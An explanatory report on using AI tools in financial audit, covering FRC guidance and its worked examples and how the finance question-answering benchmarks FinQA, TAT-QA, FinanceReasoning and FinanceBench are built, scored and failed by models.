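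The firm's specialists write prompts that tell the model to follow the headings in the minutes, to include any matter whose relevance is unclear, and to add nothing that is not in the minutes. The model must also cite the identifier of the source segment for each part of the summary. This makes invented statements less likely and easier to find, but a summary can still distort a passage it cites correctly, so somebody has to read the passage.

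The firm tests the tool on minutes from companies of different sizes and industries, and corrects the prompts when it finds problems. The auditor also has to read the minutes, so the firm does not insist on perfect accuracy. If the summary conflicts with what the auditor knows about the company, or affects the assessment of risk, the auditor rereads the cited passages more closely.

Although the tool seems to take a lot of work and the auditor must still read the minutes, it shows the auditor where to concentrate and may reveal a pattern that is easy to miss. The fictional firm considered whether a more complex system could be reliable enough to make the full reading unnecessary. It decided that this was too uncertain with current models and that having a person read the minutes was the more efficient safeguard.

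### The contract-review example

The second tool chooses which sales contracts the auditors test. It looks for signs that a company might have recorded revenue wrongly, such as refunds, bonuses or unusually long terms. The model also assesses less obvious matters, such as whether control of the goods passes to the customer over time. Ordinary software then turns the findings into a risk score, and the auditors test every contract that scores above a threshold.

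The auditors consider whether the selection as a whole fits what they know about the company, but nobody has to check how each contract was classified. The model refers uncertain cases to a person. The certification tests therefore matter much more here than in the board-minutes example. Referrals are useful but cannot be the main protection because, as the FRC warns, a model can give a wrong answer with high confidence. A person may never see a risky contract that the model confidently scores as safe. The firm can reduce this danger by lowering the threshold, but the auditors then have more contracts to test.

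The FRC expects the auditors to watch for signs that the tool has sorted the contracts badly. The FRC's earlier *AI in audit* (2025) shows how this might work in a hypothetical audit that uses a tool to search for unusual accounting entries. The tool flags some entries because their amounts are uncommon for their description. The auditors find that the amounts are correct, which suggests that the entries the tool did not flag may be the odd ones. They check those too and find that the descriptions are wrong but the transactions are genuine.

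### What firms should record

*AI in audit*, published in June 2025, also explains which records a firm can keep centrally and which belong in the file for each audit. It is not prescriptive either. The FRC expects the central records to cover what the tool does and when auditors should use it, why the firm chose the model, how it tested the tool, what training it offers, and when it approved and retired each version. If an outside supplier will not provide some of this information, the firm may be able to rely on an independent assurance report.

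The audit file can be shorter, but it should identify the tool and its version, the data or prompts the team entered, any settings it changed, and how it used the output. It should also explain why the tool was suitable and how the team made sure the data was complete and accurate. The team can leave out the version number if the firm's systems allow only the latest approved version. The more widely a firm uses a tool, the more it can record centrally.

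Teams that run a tool several times can use their judgment about whether to document each run or only the last. Documenting only the last is reasonable if the first run failed because of a typing error, but not if the first run raised doubts that the last did not.

These records could matter in an investigation. In its *Annual Enforcement Review 2026* (2026), the FRC says that people under investigation must be ready to "identify, explain and justify their use of AI". The law firm Clyde & Co, in *Financial Reporting Council Annual Enforcement Review 2026* (2026), advises firms to design their procedures and documentation so that audit teams can answer questions about their use of AI.

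### When more deficient output may be acceptable

The FRC argues that a firm may sometimes accept a higher risk of deficient output from an AI tool. It may do so if the procedure using the tool would reduce audit risk by much more than the alternatives when the output is sound, and if the expected audit risk is still lower after accounting for the chance that the output is deficient.

Marlow's figures provide a test of the argument. Its auditors can accept a detection risk of at most 10% for revenue, which corresponds to an audit risk of 5%. Suppose a conventional sample achieves exactly 10%. Suppose also that an AI tool that reads every sales document would miss a material misstatement only 2% of the time if its output were sound, but that there is a 5% chance that a deficiency in the output hides the misstatement. Detection risk with the tool is then 0.05 + (0.95 × 0.02), or 6.9%, and audit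 risk is about 3.5%, so the auditors are better off using the tool despite its flaws.

If the chance of a hidden misstatement is 12%, detection risk becomes 0.12 + (0.88 × 0.02), or about 13.8%. Audit risk rises to 6.9%, which is higher than with the sample and above the auditors' limit. The two methods give the same audit risk when the chance of a hidden misstatement is about 8.2%.

The logic is sound, but a firm would struggle to find the right percentage to use. The chance of missing a material misstatement differs from the tool's error rate on individual documents. Suppose 100 of Marlow's 20,000 sales invoices are false, at $20,000 each, for a total of $2 million. A tool that independently misses each false invoice 10% of the time would still flag about 90 of them, and the auditors would almost certainly discover the problem. But if all 100 invoices came with the same kind of forged delivery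 note, the tool might accept every one and miss the entire misstatement. Its accuracy would still be 99.5% if it was right about the other 19,900 invoices.

A manual sample could easily miss the false invoices too. A random sample of sixty would include at least one of them only about 26% of the time, and a person might also accept the forged note. The FRC is therefore right to compare the tool with the realistic alternative rather than with perfection. But a firm using this argument needs evidence about both methods, including tests on groups of documents that could all cause the tool to make the same error. The lack of formal measurement at the six largest firms in 2024 suggests that such evidence was scarce. Even if the tool performs better than the alternative, auditors have to do more work when the remaining audit risk is too high.

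### How practitioners received the guidance

The law firm Kingsley Napley (2026) welcomed clearer expectations after regulatory guidance had largely lagged behind the technology. Practitioners interviewed for the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW) article *How helpful is FRC’s guidance on generative and agentic AI?* (2026) also found the new guidance useful, but had some complaints.

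Daniel Clark, who chairs the institute's technology board, liked the three risk categories but was disappointed that automation bias was "buried in just a single paragraph". The FRC mentions it in several places, including the pages on review and oversight. Clark still has a point, because the FRC advises firms to teach strategies for avoiding the bias but gives little detail about them.

Clark also wanted advice on what to ask software suppliers, since most AI tools in audit are features of existing products. Ian Pay, the institute's head of data analytics and technology, criticised the guidance for often assuming that a firm has its own technology and methodology specialists, when smaller firms do not and depend heavily on outside suppliers. This is a serious gap because a small firm may have neither the staff to test a model thoroughly nor access to the supplier's test results.

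Konrad Bukowski-Kruszyna of the audit firm RSM UK, a member of the working group behind the guidance, told ICAEW that there was healthy demand for it but that some readers found it dense. He advised auditors to focus on the two worked examples. He also said that no firm could guarantee that a generative tool would produce the right output every time, and that firms wanting to analyse data would need to build a more rules-based tool alongside it.

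## FinQA and TAT-QA, which test calculation from a given page

FinQA and TAT-QA, both from 2021, are public collections of questions about company reports. For each question, the model receives a short extract with a table and some surrounding text, and often has to calculate the answer. Researchers still use both collections to compare models. The task resembles recalculation, the audit procedure of checking the arithmetic behind a figure, but an auditor also needs to know whether the numbers going into the calculation are right.

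### FinQA's questions and reasoning programs

*FINQA* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2021) contains 8,281 questions on 2,789 pages of earnings reports, which large American companies in the S&P 500 index published between 1999 and 2019. Eleven finance professionals hired through a freelancing website, including certified public accountants and people with MBAs, wrote up to two questions per page that would be useful in financial analysis. For each question, they set out the calculation and marked the sentences and table rows it uses.

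The table alone is enough to answer 62.4% of the questions, and the text alone is enough for 23.4%. The other 14.2% need both. Of the calculations, 59% take one step, 33% take two and 8% take three or more.

The annotators wrote each calculation as a reasoning program, a list of steps in a small language with ten operations.

| Operation | What it does |
|---|---|
| add, subtract, multiply, divide | Ordinary arithmetic on two numbers |
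| exp | Raises one number to the power of another |
| greater | Checks whether one number is larger than another |
| table-sum, table-average, table-max, table-min | Finds the total, average, largest or smallest number in a table row |

Division accounts for 45% of the operations, because ratios are so common in financial analysis.

One page in the dataset comes from the 2013 report of Kellogg, the cereal company. Its table includes these rows, in millions of dollars:

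| | 2013 | 2012 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported gross profit | 6,103 | 5,434 | 5,152 |
| Underlying operating profit | 2,098 | 2,014 | 2,109 |

Suppose the question is how much underlying operating profit changed from 2012 to 2013, as a percentage. The model has to choose the second row and the right two years, and then write this program:

1. subtract(2098, 2014), which gives 84
2. divide(#0, 2014), which gives 0.0417

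The symbol #0 stands for the result of the first step, because numbering starts at zero. The answer is 4.17%. If the model divided by the 2013 figure instead, it would get 4.00%, which looks just as plausible.

For this page, the annotator asked what the 2014 profit would be if it grew at the same rate as in 2013. The correct program divides 2,098 by 2,014 and multiplies the result by 2,098, giving about $2,186 million. Chen and colleagues' model divided 2,098 by itself, so its forecast had no growth.

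### How a wrong program can give the right number

Execution accuracy is the share of questions for which running the model's program gives the reference answer. Program accuracy is the share for which the model's program is mathematically equivalent to the annotator's. To check equivalence, the scoring software replaces the numbers with symbols and compares the two formulas, so *a* + *b* matches *b* + *a*.

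The two measures can give different results. Another FinQA page has a table of shares that employees had not yet earned outright, with 762 shares in May 2009 and 713 in May 2010, at $42 each in both years. The question asks for the percentage change in their total value. The annotator's program multiplies shares by price to get 32,004 and 29,946, then subtracts and divides to get a fall of 6.4%. The model left out the price and calculated the change in the number of shares, which is also a fall of 6.4%, but only because the price was the same in both years. If the price had risen to $45 in May 2010, the total value would have gone up by 0.3%, and the model's formula would still have given a fall of 6.4%.

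Program accuracy catches this mistake, but it can also reject correct answers. Suppose Marlow Pumps splits its $500 million of revenue into $420 million from pumps, $50 million from parts and $30 million from repairs. To find the revenue that did not come from pumps, one person might subtract 420 from 500 and another might add 50 and 30. Both get $80 million, but the formulas use different inputs, so whichever one the annotator didn't use would count as wrong. Chen and colleagues point out that execution accuracy tends to overstate performance and program accuracy tends to understate it.

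Most later studies report only whether the final number is right, but an audit reviewer also needs the formula. If Marlow's auditors save a spreadsheet with the share-count shortcut and reuse it next year, it will give a wrong answer as soon as the price changes.

### TAT-QA's answer types and the scale error

*TAT-QA* (Zhu, Lei and colleagues, 2021) presents a larger dataset, built from 182 company reports. It has 16,552 questions about 2,757 extracts, each with one table and at least two paragraphs that explain or add to it. About 30 university students of finance and similar subjects wrote the questions, and two checkers reviewed each one. The table alone is enough to answer 44.9% of the questions, and the text alone is enough for 23.6%. The other 31.5% need both, more than twice the share in FinQA.

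Many TAT-QA questions need no calculation. The model can answer them by copying a "span", which is a piece of text or a table cell. The examples below come from an extract about Microsoft's revenue.

| Answer type | Number of questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One span | 7,139 | LinkedIn's revenue in 2018: 5,259 million |
| Several spans | 2,072 | The two smallest revenue items in 2017: LinkedIn and Other |
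| Arithmetic | 6,964 | The change in gaming revenue from 2018 to 2019: 9.98% |
| Counting | 377 | Revenue items between 6,000 and 6,500 million in 2019: 2 |

A numerical answer has two parts, the number and its scale, which can be thousand, million, billion, percent or none. Zhu and colleagues treated the scale as a separate prediction because reports often give the unit only in a heading or a nearby paragraph.

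In one question, the model must calculate how much of Microsoft's 2018 revenue did not come from devices. The table, headed "in millions", shows total revenue of 110,360 and device revenue of 5,134, so the answer is 105,226 million, or about $105 billion. A model that answers "105,226 thousand" gets no credit, even though it found the right cells and subtracted correctly, because its answer is a thousandth of the true figure.

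TAT-QA is scored by exact match, which counts only answers that are entirely right, and by F1, which also gives partial credit to text answers that overlap with the reference. Under F1, a numerical answer gets zero unless the number multiplied by its scale equals the reference exactly. Zhu and colleagues also required the correct sign, because the standard scoring software they started from ignored minus signs.

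The scale can also matter in the middle of a calculation. In the same Microsoft extract, a paragraph gives commercial cloud revenue as $38.1 billion, while the table gives total revenue as 125,843 million. The cloud share is 30.28%, but a model that divides 38.1 by 125,843 without converting the units gets 0.03%. FinQA has similar questions. In one, the text describes a $1.4 billion credit facility, of which $945.5 million is one part. The correct share is 67.5%, but the original model divided by 1,000 instead of 1,400 and got 94.6%.

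Scale errors can be a large part of a model's mistakes. *Gold-Guided Programmatic Distillation for Financial Reasoning over Hybrid Tables and Text* (Dong, Zhao and Chen, 2026) tested an open-weight model with seven billion parameters on 831 TAT-QA questions, mostly arithmetic. The model got 445 wrong, and 122 of those answers had the right number but the wrong scale. Correcting those alone would have raised its accuracy from about 46% to 61%. Fine-tuning cut these errors to 22, so a model can largely learn to avoid them.

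### The original models and the 2021 scores

Zhu and colleagues called their model TAGOP, short for tagging and operators. Unlike a chatbot, it does not write its answer word by word. For the question about devices, it works in four steps:

1. It labels every table cell and every word in the paragraphs as relevant or irrelevant. Here it should mark 110,360 and 5,134.
2. It chooses one of ten operators, in this case "difference". The others include sum, average, division, change ratio and copying a cell.
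3. It decides which number comes first, because 5,134 minus 110,360 would be negative.
4. It chooses the scale, "million".

Ordinary software then does the subtraction. Because TAGOP can use only one operator per question, it could not add two expenses, 105,639 and 245,386, and then divide by a total of 19,133,139. It used only the larger expense and got 1.3% instead of 1.8%. Such failures were fairly rare. Of the 100 model errors Zhu and colleagues examined, 84 came from choosing the wrong evidence or missing some of it. Only three were scale errors, including one where the model gave a share price of 0.22 as 0.22 million.

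Chen and colleagues' model, FinQANet, first turned each table row into a sentence and selected the three rows or sentences most relevant to the question. A second part of the model then generated a reasoning program from them. A version that produced the final number directly, without a program, got only 0.3% of the questions right.

| | FinQA | TAT-QA |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 8,281 | 16,552 |
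| Questions that need both table and text | 14.2% | 31.5% |
| Answers | Calculated | Calculated, counted or copied |
| Original model, 2021 | 61.2% | 50.1% |
| People with finance training | 91.2% | 84.1% |
| Laypeople | 50.7% | Not tested |

FinQA scores are execution accuracy and TAT-QA scores are exact match, so they are not directly comparable. On TAT-QA's F1 score, TAGOP reached 58.0 and people reached 90.8. The human samples were small. Two finance professionals answered 200 FinQA questions, and TAT-QA's own annotators answered 301 TAT-QA questions.

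FinQANet answered 68% of one-step questions correctly but only 23% of those with three or more steps. It scored 67% on questions that required only the table and 44% on those that required both the table and the text. Giving it the correct rows and sentences raised its overall score to only 70%, so most of its errors came from the calculations it generated. In a sample of 50 errors, Chen and colleagues traced many to missing financial knowledge, such as how to calculate the amount a company has drawn from its credit lines.

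### Wrong and ambiguous reference answers

Some of the reference answers are wrong. Tang, E and colleagues (2025), in *FinanceReasoning*, rechecked 795 test questions from FinQA and 288 from TAT-QA, which had been converted into Python programming tasks for an earlier benchmark. They corrected wrong answers and reworded questions that were ambiguous or impossible to answer. One question used the phrase "the range of", which could mean both endpoints, such as 70.18 to 81.05, or the difference between them, 10.87.

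| | From FinQA | From TAT-QA |
|---|---|---|
| Questions checked | 795 | 288 |
| Answers corrected | 55 (6.9%) | 19 (6.6%) |
| Questions clarified | 58 (7.3%) | 9 (3.1%) |
| DeepSeek-V3, before and after | 61.8%, then 85.4% | 89.2%, then 91.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1, before and after | 60.9%, then 87.4% | 89.6%, then 93.8% |

DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 were leading open-weight models in early 2025. R1's score on the FinQA questions rose by 26.5 percentage points. The 113 corrections and clarifications can explain at most 14.2 of those points, and only if R1 had failed all 113 questions before and passed them all afterwards. Much of the remaining gain probably came from clearer instructions, because Tang and colleagues also specified the answer's units, percentage format, sign and number of decimal places. They also tightened the permitted error from 1% to 0.2%, which by itself could only have lowered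 the scores.

The original labels therefore made both models look much worse at FinQA's calculations than they were. They also hid the difference between the models, since R1 scored slightly below V3 on the old questions but two points above it on the revised ones. A model that answered all 795 questions correctly would have scored only about 93% against the old answers, so small differences near the top of a FinQA ranking mean very little. Tang and colleagues did not check the rest of the two datasets, where the error rates may differ.

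FinanceReasoning also includes revised questions from two other sources and 908 new ones. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, drafted the new questions from a library of financial formulas, and people with finance training corrected them. Tang and colleagues graded all 2,238 questions by the length and complexity of the code needed to solve them, and rated 238 as hard. Only six of the hard questions come from FinQA and none from TAT-QA, so by this measure the original datasets are mostly easy.

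### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Recent scores for the strongest models on the original FinQA and TAT-QA test sets are hard to find. DeepSeek-R1 scored 87.4% and 93.8% on the revised questions, which is a better guide to what models could do in 2025 than any score against the uncorrected answers. Models have improved a great deal since, so the best would probably score at least as high now.

On FinanceReasoning's hard questions, OpenAI's o1 had the highest score in Tang and colleagues' main comparison in 2025, 89.1%, when it wrote a program for each question. In November 2026, AIMultiple's *Benchmark of 90+ LLMs in Finance* reported that Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and Muse Wonder each answered 218 of the 238 questions correctly (91.6%). These models reasoned in words instead of writing a program. The best 2025 score with that method was DeepSeek-R1's 83.2%.

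The leading models' scores are very close. One question is worth 0.42 percentage points, and AIMultiple used one completed run for each model, so another run might change the order. AIMultiple also warns that the models' training data may include the questions, because the dataset is public. FinQA and TAT-QA have the same problem and have been public for five years.

Other evidence suggests that simple calculation from a supplied table is nearly solved. *V-FiLLM* (2026) tested six models on 250 calculation questions on real quarterly reports. The highest score was 98.4%, from Gemma-31B, an open-weight model much smaller than some of those it beat.

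Snorkel AI's *finance reasoning* leaderboard uses a different dataset, also called FinQA, which was released in 2026 and has 290 questions about 22 companies. Its questions take an average of 12 steps of reasoning and tool use, so its scores are not comparable with those on the 2021 dataset.

### What still goes wrong

Having the model write code removes most arithmetic mistakes. On FinanceReasoning's hard questions, GPT-4o got 65.6% right when it reasoned in words and 83.6% when it wrote a program. This supports the FRC's preference for leaving calculations to software. When Tang and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 plan the solution and Claude 3.5 Sonnet write the code, the combination corrected 91.7% of R1's calculation errors.

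Code does not help a model choose the right formula. Among 40 of DeepSeek-R1's failures on hard questions, 14 involved a wrong formula. When Tang and colleagues gave GPT-4o relevant formulas from their library, its score rose from 83.2% to 91.6%, the same as the best frontier models in late 2026. This suggests that giving a model the right accounting method may help an audit firm as much as buying a stronger model.

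The model can also choose the wrong figure. Shu, Liu and Xie (2026), in *Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Financial Document Question Answering*, found that arithmetic caused 38.8% of the errors in a basic system. Their own system, which wrote Python code, eliminated 88% of these errors. Extracting the wrong data then became the largest category, at 29.6% of the remaining errors. The model often extracted a figure related to the right one, such as operating income instead of operating expenses, or the 2019 amount instead of the 2020 amount.

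Asking the model to check its own answer may not help. *When Self-Verification Hurts* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes an answer that contains two correct figures from a filing but swaps their headings. A model given a general instruction to check the answer misses the swap because both figures appear in the filing.

Guo and colleagues tested three open-weight models of 8 to 24 billion parameters on FinQA and two other financial datasets. They split each answer into the facts it had to state correctly. On average, a general check fixed 8.1% of the facts that were missing or wrong and introduced errors into 6.7% of those that were right. At those rates, if a model's answers contained 800 correct facts and 200 errors, the check would fix about 16 errors and create about 54.

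They derive a simple rule from this. If *f* is the share of errors that a check fixes and *d* is the share of correct facts it spoils, the check is worthwhile only when the share of facts that are wrong is at least

d ÷ (f + d)

With the averages, this is 6.7 ÷ 14.8, or about 45%. Few firms would want to use a model that was wrong that often. On FinQA itself, the general check lowered accuracy.

A more specific check did better. Guo and colleagues first estimated whether an answer was likely to need repair. If so, they told the model what to check, such as which year a figure belonged to, and limited what it could change. This fixed 14.6% of the errors and made 2.1% of the correct facts wrong. The same model wrote and checked each answer, so the experiment did not test the FRC's suggestion of using a second model. A firm that adds a checking step should measure both the errors it catches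 and the correct answers it makes wrong.

### Rounding, signs and answer formats

Two studies can report different scores for the same answers because they use different scoring rules. For example, Kellogg's operating profit rose by 4.1708%, which an annotator might write as 0.0417 and a model might round in several ways.

| Model's answer | Within 1% of the exact value | Within 0.2% of the exact value |
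|---|---|---|
| 4.17% | Right | Right |
| 4.2% | Right | Wrong |
| 4% | Wrong | Wrong |
| 4.17, with no percent sign | Wrong, unless the software converts it | Wrong, unless the software converts it |

*Improved LLM Agents for Financial Document Question Answering* (2025), which uses both FinQA and TAT-QA, accepts 0.979 when the reference answer is 0.98. *Architecture Matters More Than Scale* (2026) converts FinQA answers to a standard form, then separately reports exact and near matches. A FinQA score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which answers were counted as correct.

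Strict rules can also fail an answer that is nearly right. In AIMultiple's test, the reference answer to a question about a bond was 4.92%, and Gemini 4 Argon failed with 4.94%. Another model mentioned 4.92% but also gave a range of 4.90% to 4.95%. The software that extracted the answers picked 4.90% and marked it wrong. A third model passed with 4.92%, although its explanation gave this as 49 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) instead of 492.

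Signs cause a similar problem. When asked how much a balance fell, one person may answer 49 and another −49. A scorer that ignores signs accepts both, but it also accepts the answer of a model that subtracts in the wrong order and reports a rise as a fall. TAGOP made this mistake when it calculated a change from 20% to 39% as 20 minus 39. Benchmarks should specify which sign to use in the answer format, as FinanceReasoning does.

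None of these rules matches how auditors decide whether an error matters. Marlow's revenue is $500 million, so a 1% tolerance would accept a $5 million error, more than twice its materiality of $2 million. A 0.2% tolerance would accept a $1 million error, which is below its performance materiality of $1.5 million. But on a $3,000 expense, the 0.2% tolerance would reject a $7 error that no auditor would care about. A firm that tests a model on its own documents could record the size of each error in dollars as well as counting right and wrong answers.

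### The audit skills that each dataset tests

FinQA mainly tests the arithmetic in recalculation. A model that does well on it can probably compute Marlow's gross margin or sales growth from a short table. Auditors also use such ratios in analytical procedures. TAT-QA tests this arithmetic too, but it is a better test of whether a model can read a note beside a table. Marlow's accounts might list $30 million of bank loans in a table and explain in the paragraph below that $10 million is due within a year. To find how much is due later, an auditor has to subtract the second figure from the first and get the units right.

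The extracts are much simpler than most audit files. FinQA's tables average about six rows, because Chen and colleagues excluded tables with more than 20 rows and those with complicated nested layouts. They also left out pages with more than one table. TAT-QA's tables have between 3 and 30 rows. A model recomputing Marlow's depreciation might have to work through a list of several thousand machines, some bought or sold during the year.

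Both datasets also supply the relevant page, which someone has to find first in an audit. When Shu and colleagues made their system search for the passages instead, it scored 76.8% on FinQA and 75.0% on TAT-QA. Searching clearly makes the task harder, but the gap between these scores and DeepSeek-R1's does not show how much harder, because Shu and colleagues used a different system and scoring method from Tang and colleagues.

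Neither dataset tests whether a model notices a missing document or a wrong figure in the table. A model could calculate Marlow's sales growth correctly from revenue that still included the pumps shipped in January.

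## FinanceBench, which tests finding the answer in a company's filings

FinQA and TAT-QA give the model the page that contains the answer. In the harder versions of FinanceBench (Islam, Kannappan and colleagues, November 2023), the model or its search software has to find that page in a company's filings, the reports that a listed company must submit to a regulator. FinanceBench contains 10,231 questions about 40 companies listed in the United States. The questions draw on 361 filings from 2015 to 2023, most of them 10-Ks, the annual reports that American companies file with the SEC. Each question comes with an answer, the passage that supports it and a page number.

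FinanceBench is closer to audit work than FinQA is, because auditors also have to search long documents. But each question concerns a single company, and Islam and colleagues describe the filings as "properly-audited and well-written documents". A client's contracts, emails and scanned delivery notes are often much less tidy.

### How annotators made the questions

| Question type | Companies | Full set | Open sample |
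|---|---|---|---|
| Metrics-generated | 32 | 7,983 | 50 |
| Novel-generated | 37 | 1,323 | 50 |
| Domain-relevant | 37 | 925 | 50 |

For the metrics-generated questions, two annotators copied up to 18 standard figures, such as revenue and net income, from each company's main financial statements for 2015 to 2022. Software then combined the figures into ratios and inserted them into question templates. One question asks for Amazon's operating income in 2019, and another for PepsiCo's depreciation and amortisation as a percentage of its 2021 revenue.

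The domain-relevant questions are 25 standard questions an analyst might ask about any company, such as whether it paid a dividend in the last year. When a question doesn't suit a company, the reference answer explains why. Gross margin, for example, means little for a bank.

Annotators wrote each novel-generated question for a particular company and report. Islam and colleagues asked them for realistic questions that needed reasoning, but later found that many in the open sample only required extracting a fact.

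FinanceBench classifies 66% of its 8,908 metrics-generated and domain-relevant questions as numerical reasoning, 28% as extraction alone, and 6% as logical reasoning, such as judging whether a company's margins are consistent.

The annotators had experience in finance and passed a short screening test. Five of the original 20 left early because their work was poor, and Islam and colleagues discarded it. A senior analyst supervised the others and checked about 10% to 20% of each person's cases every week. At the end, the team reviewed about 10% of the domain-relevant and novel-generated questions. These precautions are reasonable, but most of the answers were probably never checked by a second person.

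Only 150 of the 10,231 questions are public, and most published scores use them. Islam and colleagues released this sample for noncommercial use, and Patronus AI, the company where most of them worked, licenses the full set. Metrics-generated questions make up 78% of the full set but only a third of the sample, so a score on the sample is not an estimate of the score on the full set. Each question in the sample counts for two-thirds of a percentage point, which makes small differences between systems hard to interpret.

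### Five ways to supply the documents

Islam and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-4-Turbo, Claude 2 and Llama 2 in five set-ups:

- **Closed book:** the model receives only the question and has to rely on its training.
- **Oracle:** the model also receives the page or financial statement that contains the evidence.
- **Single store:** software searches the correct filing and gives the model the passages it finds.
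- **Shared store:** software searches all the filings together.
- **Long context:** the model receives the whole filing, cut to roughly 100,000 tokens (words and word fragments) if it is too long.

FinanceBench used a vector store for its searches, a database that represents each passage as a list of numbers. Passages with similar meanings have similar numbers, so the software converts the question into numbers too and returns the closest passages. This works less well when many passages are nearly the same, such as a company's balance sheets from different years.

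Querying the shared store is most like searching an audit firm's whole document system, while querying the single store is more like asking about a file the auditor has already opened.

People graded all the answers, allowing small rounding differences and accepting valid answers that differed from the reference. They marked an answer wrong if its reasoning contradicted the evidence, even when the result was right. This rule is stricter than FinQA's execution accuracy and closer to what an audit reviewer needs.

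| Set-up | Model | Correct | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed book | GPT-4-Turbo | 14 | 5 | 131 |
| Shared store | Llama 2 | 29 | 104 | 17 |
| Shared store | GPT-4-Turbo | 29 | 20 | 101 |
| Single store | Llama 2 | 62 | 81 | 7 |
| Single store | GPT-4-Turbo | 75 | 17 | 58 |
| Long context | Claude 2 | 114 | 32 | 4 |
| Long context | GPT-4-Turbo | 118 | 26 | 6 |
| Oracle | GPT-4-Turbo | 128 | 22 | 0 |

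Each row covers the 150 open questions. The paper prints 126 refusals for the closed-book test, but its totals only add up with 131.

These models are now three years old, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models can do, but the differences between the set-ups are more useful. GPT-4-Turbo answered 85% of the questions correctly when it had the right page and 19% when software had to search all the filings. With the whole filing in the prompt, it scored 79% when the question came after the filing and 25% when the question came before.

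### Why refusals and wrong answers need separate counts

The paper's best-known result is that GPT-4-Turbo with retrieval failed on 81% of the questions, answering 20 wrongly (13%) and refusing to answer 101 (67%). GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 2 each got 29 questions right with the shared store, but Llama 2 gave 104 wrong answers. When it answered, GPT-4-Turbo was right 59% of the time, compared with 22% for Llama 2.

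An auditor would much prefer refusals to wrong answers, but an accuracy score counts both equally as failures. Suppose Marlow's auditors ask a model whether a loan agreement sets a minimum profit. If the model replies that it cannot find the clause, somebody reads the agreement. If it wrongly answers that there is no minimum, the auditors may never check, and they could miss a breach that makes the whole loan repayable at once.

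Better access to the documents does not necessarily reduce the number of wrong answers. GPT-4-Turbo gave 26 wrong answers with the whole filing in its prompt, six more than with the shared store, because it attempted far more questions. The answers it gave were more likely to be right, as the share of attempted answers that were wrong fell from 41% to 18%. But a reviewer would have had more errors to find, among many more correct answers.

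A model can also avoid wrong answers by refusing too often, so a firm needs to know how often the model answers wrongly and how often it refuses. Measuring both properly requires some questions whose answers are not in the documents. *Show Your Work* (2026) includes 125 of these in a test of 1,000 questions and scores the "not found" replies separately. For the other 875, the model must support its answer with an exact quotation from the filing.

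### One question from search to citation

One of the open questions asks for the net receivables of Amcor, a packaging company, at the end of its 2020 financial year. Kobeissi and Langlais (2026), in *Decomposing Retrieval Failures in RAG for Long-Document Financial Question Answering*, reproduce the relevant part of the balance sheet, in millions of dollars:

| | 30 June 2020 | 30 June 2019 |
|---|---|---|
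| Trade receivables, net | 1,615.9 | 1,864.3 |

The reference answer is $1,616 million. A system can go wrong at each of four steps.

**Retrieval** requires the system to find the right company, filing and page. Amcor's financial year ends in June, so a system that treats "2020" as the calendar year will look for the wrong date. Daloopa, which sells financial data, reports results for companies with such offset years separately in *An Open Source Benchmark to Measure LLM Accuracy in Financial Retrieval*. The system might also return a table for a subsidiary or a single division. Spörer (2026), in *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?*, found that people and models easily confuse a division's figures with those of the whole company.

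Once it has the correct page, the model has to extract the figure from the correct row and column. The 2019 figure is right beside the 2020 one and is $248.4 million higher.

Questions about profit carry another risk, because many companies also publish an adjusted profit that leaves out costs they consider unusual. Marlow might report a pre-tax profit of $40 million and an adjusted profit of $46 million that excludes the cost of closing a factory. Both figures would be in its annual report, and they would differ by three times materiality. FinanceBench's question about Amazon avoids the ambiguity by specifying "unadjusted operating income".

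**Calculation.** The Amcor question only needs rounding, but questions about growth or ratios carry the same risks as in FinQA, such as dividing by the wrong year's figure. Daloopa also found that several systems calculated figures the company had already reported, which creates an unnecessary chance of error.

The model should cite the filing and the page so that a reviewer can check the figure quickly. A correct citation does not prove the answer is right, because a model that mistakenly took the 2019 figure could cite the same page.

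Software can do part of this checking. Tesseract Academy's *Provenance beats plausibility, but only if you scope it* (2026) checked whether the figures in the graded answers from 2023 appeared on the evidence page. This flagged 57% of the wrong answers. When the software searched the whole filing instead, it flagged fewer than 4%. A typical filing contains about 1,270 different numbers, so nearly any figure will match one by chance, and a citation to a whole annual report is almost useless as a check.

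More than half of the answers that the page-level check flagged were right. These were often calculated ratios, which do not appear on the page. The check also used the correct page, supplied by the dataset, which an auditor would not have. If an auditor checked a figure against the page the model cited, a figure from the wrong filing would pass.

*FinVerify* (2026) uses XBRL, the machine-readable format in which companies tag each figure in a filing with a standard accounting concept. The tags also include the date, so checking a model's answer against them could reveal that it took Amcor's 2019 figure. This works only for tagged figures, and Marlow's invoices and loan agreements have no tags.

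### How much depends on the search

A search can find the right filing but miss the page with the answer. Kobeissi and Langlais describe this as a frequent failure, after which the model gives a plausible guess. They trained software to rank pages by relevance and searched for passages only within the top 20. This method found the right pages more often, including in filings outside the training data.

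Spörer found a similar pattern in a larger test, which asked twenty models 2,967 questions about 495 annual reports from around the world. Every model received the same five passages for each question. Missing or incomplete passages accounted for 48.9% of the failures, and misunderstanding the passages for 44.7%. A stronger model would help with the misunderstandings, but not when the search missed the relevant page.

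An agent can get around this by searching again. *AgenticRAG* (Suresh, Mak and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study, gave models tools to search the collection, look for words inside a document, open it at a chosen line and summarise what they found. For the Amcor question, an agent could search for the 2020 annual report, look for "trade receivables" in it and open the balance sheet to read the column headings. If it opened the 2019 report by mistake, it could notice the date and go back.

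With these tools, GPT-5-mini answered 92% of the open questions correctly, compared with 94% when it received the right pages. A conventional single search scored 24%. On these questions, the agent almost closed the large gap seen in 2023, but it used about 115,000 tokens per question, nearly eight times as many as a single search.

The 24% is less certain than the 92% because it does not correspond to a whole number of questions out of 150. Suresh and colleagues may have averaged several runs or used fewer questions, but the gap between the two figures is too large for this to change the conclusion.

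### Scores in 2026

The best documented later scores on the 150 open questions come from papers published in 2026.

| Source | System | Documents | Grader | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suresh and colleagues | GPT-5-mini | Correct pages supplied | Language model, with manual review | 94.0% |
| Suresh and colleagues | GPT-5-mini agent | 84 filings | Language model, with manual review | 92.0% |
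| Suresh and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent | 84 filings | Language model, with manual review | 91.8% |
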